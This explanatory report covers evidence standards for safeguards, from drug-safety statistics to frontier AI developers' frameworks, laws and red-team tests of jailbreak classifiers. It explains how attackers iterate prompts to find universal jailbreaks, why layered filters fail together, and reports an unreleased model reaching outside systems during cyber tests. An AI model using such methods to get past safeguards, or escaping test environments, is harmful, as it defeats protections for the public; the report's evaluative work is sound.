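Showing that a drug causes a rare harm can take far fewer cases than showing that a rare harm was prevented. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) explains that some serious conditions, such as aplastic anemia (a failure of the bone marrow), hardly ever arise on their own. A well-documented case with no other likely explanation is therefore a warning sign even without a control group. No single case can show prevention in the same way, because nobody can identify the patient who would have been injured.

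### When harm was already falling

More cases make luck a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out other causes. Suppose that the number of people a drug injures falls by 10% a year, from 1,000 to 900, 810, 729 and then 656. A safety program starts after the third year and doesn't change this trend. The average still falls from 903 a year before the program to 693 after it. With thousands of injuries, this 23% fall is far too large to be luck, but the program didn't cause it. The FDA's reviewers had this problem with long-acting opioids, where harm was falling before the training began.

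An interrupted time series, the method used in the Medicare study of fentanyl, accounts for this by projecting the earlier trend forward. In the example, the projected figures are 729 and 656, which match the actual figures, so the estimated effect is zero. If the actual figures had been 600 and 540, the estimated effect would have been an 18% reduction. The method can also detect a benefit that a comparison of averages would miss, such as when a program stops harm from rising further.

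In its usual form, the method fits the equation

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Here Y is the amount of harm, T is time, and X is 0 before the program and 1 after it starts. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the trend before the program. The program's effect appears in β₂ as a sudden change in level, in β₃ as a change in the trend, or in both.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate the method with Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. Using 59 months of hospital records, they estimate that admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies fell by 11%. They recommend deciding in advance whether to expect a sudden or gradual change, since an analyst who tries several patterns may find one that fits by chance.

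The method can still go wrong if something else changes at about the same time. For example, Italian hospitals had been adopting a new blood test for heart damage, which could have changed how many cases they recorded. Safety programs are especially prone to this problem because, as *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* points out, a well-publicized incident often leads to several reforms at once.

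Programs also tend to start after an unusually bad period, which is often partly bad luck. If a road junction usually has about 10 crashes a year and happens to have 16, the next year will probably be better even if nobody changes anything. According to a report for FDOT, Florida's transportation department, simple before-and-after studies exaggerate the benefit of road improvements because officials choose to improve the places with the most crashes.

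A comparison group helps with both problems. Suppose injuries fall from 1,000 to 700 in a region with the program, and from 1,000 to 800 in a similar region without it. The general decline accounts for 200 of the 300 fewer injuries, and we can attribute the other 100 to the program if the two regions would otherwise have followed the same trend. Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, tested several ways of using comparison groups on simulated data and found that analysts often cannot detect when this assumption is false. Their own work included a trial in which police in three areas of Scotland carried naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, and other police areas served as the comparison.

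If a regulator wants everyone to have the safeguard eventually, it can stagger the start. Four regions might begin in January, April, July and October, in random order, so that those still waiting serve as the comparison. If injuries fall in each region soon after its own start date, an outside cause could explain the pattern only if it reached the regions in the same random order. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) explains that randomizing the order prevents anyone from picking favorable regions to go first. The analysis still has to adjust for the date, because on average the data without the safeguard come from earlier months.

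Withdrawing a safeguard can also help show whether it prevented harm. If harm falls when a program starts and rises again when it ends, the pattern is less likely to be a coincidence.

### When people try to defeat the safeguard

The calculations so far assume that harm happens at a fairly steady rate. That is reasonable for a side effect such as neutropenia, but much less so for an AI filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, because an attacker can keep changing the request until a version gets through.

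Suppose the filter misses 1 in 10,000 of the possible wordings of a request. A person who tries one wording at random will almost certainly fail, but a person who uses a program to try 10,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and with 30,000 the chance is 95%. An attacker who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer. The attacker can then reuse a wording that works and post it online, and the filter may fail for nearly everyone who copies it. The developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 could therefore be correct for random wordings and still be useless for predicting how often the filter will fail in use.

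For the same reason, testers cannot count every attempt by a skilled attacker as a separate trial. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial would require a different person to start over with no information from the first. Suppose ten separate expert teams all fail. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of similar teams that would succeed. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 teams, all of them failing.

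### Why two layers may be little better than one

Developers often respond to these limits by adding more safeguards. If each of two filters misses 10% of dangerous requests, multiplying the rates to estimate that 1% will get past both is valid only if the filters fail independently.

If two filters each miss 100 of the same 1,000 dangerous requests when used alone, the share that gets past both depends on how much their failures overlap. If the failures are unrelated, the second filter misses 10 of the 100 requests that the first missed, and 1% of the original requests get through. But both filters may miss the same requests, such as those in an uncommon language. If the second filter misses half of the 100, 5% get through. If it misses all of them, 10% get through and the second filter has added nothing.

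The error from assuming that safeguards fail independently grows with the number of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten measures that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in 1 in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. Real safeguards are usually somewhere in between. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of a layered AI defense in which failures tended to coincide in every pair of layers the researchers could measure.

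Drug programs can have the same weakness. A pharmacist who checks a doctor's form is not an independent safeguard if the doctor filled in the form without checking the patient. The safest approach is to test the layers together and count what gets past all of them. Even that count may not apply to an attacker who designs a request to defeat every layer at once.

### What attack tests can still show

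*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that one verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how often it would happen. A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because it is evidence only about the methods the testers tried.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a safeguard works if the same testers would probably have broken a weak one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test flags an unsafe system 90% of the time and wrongly flags an acceptable one 10% of the time. An acceptable system is then nine times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass is strong evidence that the system is acceptable. If the test wrongly flagged acceptable systems 85% of the time, an acceptable system would be only one and a half times as likely to pass, and a pass would be very weak evidence.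 Testers can estimate their success rate against unsafe systems by trying the same methods on one with a known weakness.

Testers can also measure how much effort an attack takes. If skilled teams needed 2 hours to defeat an old filter and 40 hours to defeat its replacement, the new filter is probably better at stopping people with little time or skill. If a team gives up after 200 hours, that is evidence about attackers with similar skills, tools and access. Neither result sets a minimum time for all attackers, since a better attacker or someone with a new AI tool might be much faster. An attack that took an expert 40 hours to find may take the next person a minute to copy, so testers should also check whether it works for someone without the expert's skill.

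## What must AI developers show today before a safeguard counts as sufficient?

As of late 2026, AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether their safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each promised to check their safeguards before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. But none of their frameworks sets a failure rate that a safeguard must stay below, and insiders at each company make the final decision. American state laws require developers to publish their plans and follow them, but don't require proof that the safeguards work. The European Union's code of practice calls for more evidence but lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

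### The three frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a published framework. Of the three compared here, Anthropic revises its framework most often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, was the fifth version that year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest, and the company was preparing a replacement in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

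| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, or crosses one of three other thresholds | The model reaches High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | The model reaches a critical capability level |
| Test of sufficiency | A "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely (a recommendation, not a guarantee) | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Risks are down to a manageable level |
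| Evidence | Risk Report, drawing on red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence | Safeguards Report, with measurements of each safeguard | Safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
| Outside review | Mandatory only in limited cases | Optional | "Where required or appropriate" |
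| Effect of competitors | Most promises to delay depend on them | Can relax safeguards, under conditions | Under the 2025 policy, adoption may depend on what others do |

The triggers concern what a model could do without safeguards, and two of them compare the model with earlier technology. OpenAI asks whether a model would help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Because these dates are fixed, a new model can't look harmless just because an equally dangerous one is already on sale. Neither company has set a similar baseline for judging its safeguards.

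### What counts as enough

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before releasing a model with High capability, OpenAI staff list the plausible ways the release could cause such harm and choose safeguards for each. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and what result it must reach. The Safeguards Report includes all of this, an estimate of the remaining risk, and any limitations in the evidence.

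This resembles the FDA's current recommendation that drug programs set a target before launch. But OpenAI's staff set the targets themselves, and the framework contains no figures. A filter that catches 95% of dangerous requests could count as sufficient for one release, while another release might need a filter that catches 99.99%. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

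For the simpler chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that all AI developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should include a strong case that users cannot reliably keep getting around the safeguards. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but says it cannot guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

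The company's own plan is to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. These include classifiers, which are AI filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. The classifiers must be at least as robust as the company's first version. This is an odd standard, because attackers' tools improve every year and newer models contain more dangerous knowledge. A filter could match the 2025 version and still leave the public less safe than in 2025.

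The gap between recommendation and plan is wider for novel weapons. Anthropic recommends safeguards that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to break reliably, and security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. It plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It does not say it expects to meet its own recommendation.

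A "strong argument" is much the same as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long one about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. It has eight main claims, some with subclaims. The claims include that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the company's monitoring would probably limit the damage. This structure lets readers find the weakest step, but they may disagree about how unlikely "somewhat unlikely" is, and about how many such steps an argument can include and still be strong.

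Google DeepMind also uses safety cases. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe the company's reviews before external launches as detailed analyses of how it has reduced risks to manageable levels. As at the other two companies, someone has to decide which levels of risk are manageable.

All three standards are about results. Anthropic's comes closest to requiring outcome evidence, since "significantly more likely" implies a comparison with a world in which the model had not been released. But most of the evidence the companies name is proxy evidence from pre-release tests.

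### Who decides

At Anthropic, staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

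Anthropic has gone furthest in making outside review part of its policy. It must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. In a securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so the requirement probably applies. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, has also been able to ask for a review.

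The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. The policy also provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This review is meant to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it provides implementation evidence. It could establish that the right people signed the right report on time without establishing whether the report was correct.

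OpenAI will have outsiders test its safeguards if it decides a release warrants it and if good testers are available. Google DeepMind's summary of its framework mentions involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". An analysis of the April update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new governance section as thin and the framework as still reliant on internal judgment.

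An AI company can do more than its own policy requires. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, testing and audits. Evaluators with that access could check whether the evidence in a Risk Report is complete, which a reader of the redacted version cannot do.

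### How the promises changed

The biggest change since 2025 is that Anthropic loosened its promise on safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. The pledge did not depend on what anyone else did. Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026.

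Anthropic reasoned that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. The company warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Perhaps neither will ever apply in a close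 race between secretive companies.

OpenAI has kept its basic promise, but since April 2025 it has allowed an exception. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions.

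The reasoning behind these clauses is sound. If anyone can get the same dangerous help from an unguarded model, a filter on a second model prevents less harm, while still inconveniencing legitimate users. But every company can reason this way, so one careless release could lower the standard across the industry. OpenAI's conditions are a reasonable way to limit this risk, provided someone outside the company can check them.

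Other changes made the frameworks stricter. Anthropic must now publish Risk Reports and disclose when it has removed material from them. Google DeepMind's April update raised the security it expects against misuse risks by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. A year earlier, Anthropic had loosened its own requirements for protecting against insiders.

### Declaring the condition met

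On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, named for the third of its AI Safety Levels. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established this. Its policy required the safeguards on a publicly available product to pass intensive red-teaming. Anthropic had set out its plans for the protections in October 2024: access controls, classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for closing off new ways around the classifiers.

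In the announcement *Activating ASL-3 Protections* and an accompanying report, Anthropic described its classifiers, security controls and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find a way past the safeguards. These descriptions are implementation evidence, and the red-teaming and bounties supplied proxy evidence. Field evidence on Opus 4 could only come later.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the standard so that it left out all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat came from many people using an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. The argument is plausible, but the company changed the test just before announcing that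 it had passed, and no outsider had to approve the change.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability in biology as a precaution. OpenAI described its safeguards in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, and reported tests of them, including red-teaming by outsiders. The published case again combined implementation evidence with proxy evidence.

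Developers reuse safeguards from earlier models and cite those releases in support of new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, reports that the model has the same expanded biological safeguards as two previous models, and cyber safeguards "comparably robust" to those on one of them. Anthropic had also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a very serious way around the safeguards. In its framework, OpenAI likewise expects most releases to need few new safeguards. Reuse makes sense when models are similar, and it builds up a longer record of testing, but it also passes any undiscovered weakness from one model to the next.

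OpenAI's Astra arrived before the standard for judging its safeguards. The company's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still preparing the update on August 18, 2026. By then, eWeek reported, an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cyber tests, and OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of one kind of training. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

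The same post covers the model's capabilities, the safeguards required at that level and how well Astra's safeguards resist abuse. Publishing this is better than publishing nothing, but the framework had no Critical standard against which an outsider could have checked the result. The European drug studies had the same weakness when companies set no threshold for success in advance.

Companies can also hold back a model when their frameworks don't require it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security could keep up. Under its policy, Anthropic can do this in any circumstances, and it can reverse that decision unless one of the two situations involving competitors applies.

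### What the law adds

Company frameworks came before the laws in California, New York and the EU, and according to GovAI they became a foundation for those laws. The laws therefore share much of the frameworks' structure, including each developer's freedom to choose its own standard.

| Law or code | Must the developer publish a plan? | Must it follow the plan? | Must it prove that the safeguards work? |
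|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No set level of effectiveness |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | It gives the plan to the regulator, and publishes a summary where necessary | Yes, if it signs | Partly: it must justify a finding that the risk is acceptable |

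SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they judge whether their safeguards are adequate and how they use outside assessors. It does not require them to use outside assessors or to reach a particular level of protection. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which includes making a materially false statement about following the framework. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

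This turns a voluntary promise into an enforceable one, which is an improvement over the company policies. It also gives developers a reason to promise little, because they can obey the law by keeping minimal commitments but may break it by falling slightly short of ambitious ones. Perhaps for this reason, Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal commitments in separate documents. Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework for legal requirements that differ from its policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code, and noted that its Preparedness Framework goes beyond the law in places. A developer that violates its better-known policy may therefore not be breaking the law.

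New York's law is similar, but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, as *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explained. The audits will produce better implementation evidence if auditors compare a company's records with its framework, and independent proxy evidence if they rerun the attack tests.

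The EU code applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act already requires the makers of these models to test them against attack and reduce serious risks, and the code is one way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. A signatory may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error, and the model's safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them. The signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining its reasoning and monitor the model after release. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe.

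The code comes closest of the four to the test for the strictest drug programs, because release depends on a judgment about risk and a regulator sees the evidence. But the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to apply them, whereas the FDA makes the equivalent judgment itself before it lets a drug onto the market.

### The evidence these rules produce

The requirements produce plenty of implementation and proxy evidence, less field evidence and no real outcome evidence.

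| | Implementation | Proxy | Field | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safeguards described in Risk Reports, yearly review of procedure | Red-teaming, bug bounties | Threat intelligence, monitoring of misuse | An argument about likelihood, with no measured comparison |
| OpenAI | Safeguards listed for each route to harm | Measurements of each safeguard, optional outside testing | Review if a safeguard seems to be failing | An estimate of remaining risk |
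| Google DeepMind | Safeguards described in the safety case | Tests cited in the safety case | No fixed measure | A judgment that the risk is manageable |
| State laws | Published frameworks, compliance, Illinois audits | Test results that a developer chooses to rely on | Incident reports | None |
| EU code | Framework, report to the AI Office | Attack tests, independent evaluation | Monitoring after release, incident reports | A judgment that the risk is acceptable |

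Some of these requirements are more demanding than the table suggests. Anthropic aimed to find at least as many serious ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. But the target measures how well the company searches for ways past the classifiers, and a better search could find more of them even if the classifiers had not changed.

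Field evidence about safeguards is weaker than it looks, because developers don't have to report every failure. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves actual harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. If a filter misses a thousand requests for help with weapons in a year and nobody is hurt, the developer has no incidents to report.

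## How are AI safeguards tested before release, and what do the tests show?

Testers have found ways past the safeguards on almost every AI system they have examined. Experts now need hours or days to get past the safeguards on the best-defended systems, but only minutes on others. These tests measure how hard a safeguard is to beat. Estimating how much harm it prevents requires further assumptions about who the attackers are and how long they will keep trying.

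### The layers of a safeguard

Developers usually protect a model with several safeguards at once. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and use classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. They also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns in a person's requests over time, so that they can suspend the account or, in serious cases, tell the police. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists similar safeguards for its models. Developers may also check customers' identities, because a banned user can open another account.

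### A procedure in five steps

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested advanced models since 2023 and has proposed a standard way to evaluate these layers. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it is making.
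2. Describe the safeguards. The plan should cover measures that block dangerous help, measures that keep dangerous people off the system, and measures that keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red-teaming, fixed sets of test prompts and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
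4. Plan to test the safeguards again after release, because people will invent new attacks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan for retesting are enough. The developer should write down its reasons, show them to outsiders for criticism and, ideally, publish a version without the sensitive details.

These steps come from the AI Security Institute's paper *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which has an accompanying template of questions for developers.

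The procedure is voluntary and has no pass mark, so two developers could follow all five steps and accept very different levels of protection. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* warns that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Its recommendations include shared benchmarks and standard reporting of how easily people can get past each safeguard.

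### Anthropic's classifier tests

Some of the most detailed published tests are of Anthropic's classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty for attacks on a prototype. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a subject. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice building a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions.

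The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours (the central estimate was 4,720) and submitted 113 reports. An automated grader compared their answers with those of a model without safeguards. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model, and none matched its detail on more than five. But nine reports reached half its detail on at least seven questions, so the verdict depends on the threshold chosen. Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because the attackers had found ways to satisfy the grader.

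The prototype was too strict to release because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then built a more lenient version, focused on chemical weapons, and tested it on automated attacks of kinds it had not used in training. This version blocked 95% of them, while the model with refusal training alone blocked 14%. The new version also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

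The bounty hunters spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype. The version with the 0.38% refusal rate was a different system, and it underwent only automated tests.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts with different safeguards switched on. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards and 14% of the time against one with refusal training. Adding a filter on inputs cut this to 2%, and adding one on outputs cut it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to try to get them past the filters. Even so, most of the reduction clearly came from the filters.

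A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported attacks on four more of the company's systems. Attackers now had eight questions. The researchers counted a serious weakness whenever a single attack produced more than five answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack effort | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks |
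|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for inputs and outputs | 695,000 queries | 13 | Four at half detail, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads each answer together with the question | 226,000 queries | 2 | One at half detail, after 100 hours |
| A cheap filter, with a stronger one for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 queries | 5 | None at full detail in the bounty, but other experts found some |
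| The same arrangement, plus a check on the model's internal activity | Over 1,700 hours | Lowest rate of the four | None at full detail |

The second system had fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per query as the first, but the two had only 15 between them. If the systems were equally strong, the second would still have two or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance.

Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak that gave full detail for the third system, but expert attackers outside the program found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, the system would have looked secure even though skilled people could defeat it.

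A successful attack can also leave the attacker with a weaker model. Cunningham and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test with two attacks applied. It fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. This loss of accuracy gives some protection, but the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

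### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A filter that blocks everything stops every attack, so the share of attacks a filter blocks means little unless we also know how often it refuses harmless requests. Scale AI argues for measuring both in the introduction to *Fortress*, its benchmark for safeguards.

Anthropic made large progress by this measure. The 2025 prototype would have refused about 440,000 of every million requests, and the last of the 2026 systems would have refused about 500. That last system was also more than 40 times cheaper to run than the second system in the table. Both improvements also matter for safety, because a company is more likely to keep a filter running if it is cheap and rarely annoys customers.

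Almost all of those 500 refusals are probably mistakes, since very few people ask for help with weapons of mass destruction. If ten requests in every million were dangerous and the filter caught all ten, the other 490 refusals, or 98%, would be mistakes.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused most often. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary conversations, so a filter that few users notice could obstruct a chemist every day. Chemists who switch to another model because of it are no longer counted in the traffic, much as the surveys of clozapine prescribers left out doctors who had stopped prescribing it. GovAI recommends that developers report wrongful refusals and give vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions and more oversight.

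### How long the attacks take

The AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its own experts need to defeat them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined by December 2025, but the effort required varied widely. On one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public, and the model then complied with 98% of requests for help with biological misuse. On a model released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours to develop a new attack, which worked 89% of the time.

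The British government's press statement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That reads too much into a comparison between two models. The first figure is mostly time spent looking up a known attack, while the second is time spent inventing one. Once somebody publishes the second attack, repeating the test might take 10 minutes again.

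Other comparisons by the AI Security Institute show how uneven the protection was:

- Two recent models from different companies differed more than tenfold in the time needed for a biological jailbreak, and the weaker one took 30 minutes.
- One model took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of dangerous request.
- A model with open weights, which anyone can download and alter, took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model.

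The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much work each company puts into its defenses. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Biological misuse may also be easier to block than some other kinds, because fewer legitimate users need the same information.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Automation makes expert hours a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength, because an attack that once took a specialist all day may come to require only computing time.

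The cost of a jailbreak may be a better measure. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and that a jailbreak in Grok's weakest subject cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, so the actual cost for those two could be just above that or far higher.

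### A fault that the other layers hid

SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release in November 2026. OpenAI supplied several versions, including one without the biological classifiers, which let the testers examine the model's own refusals. In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the early version without classifiers refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them.

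After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100% of requests. The versions with all their safeguards switched on had refused every request throughout, so testing only the complete system would have missed the problem. If someone had then bypassed the classifiers, the model itself would have refused almost nothing. Testers therefore need to test the layers separately as well as together.

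This is a good example of outside testing leading to a fix before release. It is weaker evidence that the fix is thorough, because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed and SecureBio reports the improvement on that same test. The schedule was also tight. SecureBio first got access on October 26, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

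### From hours of attack to an estimate of harm

Suppose the best attack on a filter takes an expert 40 hours. Whether that is enough protection depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how many of them would give up sooner.

In a simple estimate, Sharma and colleagues treated a weapons project as a series of steps and assumed, based on their most successful attacker, a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps would then be 0.6%. But this assumes that success at one step does not affect the chances at the next, and a universal jailbreak is dangerous because it works on nearly all of them.

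A safety case can make such assumptions explicit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case. A developer can argue that a model is safe simply because it lacks a dangerous capability, but once the model has that capability, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of this kind for an imaginary developer. The developer has to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm, such as a certain number of deaths a year. Three of the paper's six authors were at the AI Security Institute.

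The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards. Experts write a set of dangerous requests that covers the main routes to the harm. Each member of a red team tries to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer records how many they have obtained after each hour of work. Banning testers' accounts would disrupt the test, so the developer instead adds the time they would have lost to a ban. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

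Next comes a model of the attackers. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 each. (FAR.AI's $14,000 falls well within that budget.) Experts estimate how many novices attempt the attack each year, how long each will persist and how likely each is to succeed after a given time. The expected harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

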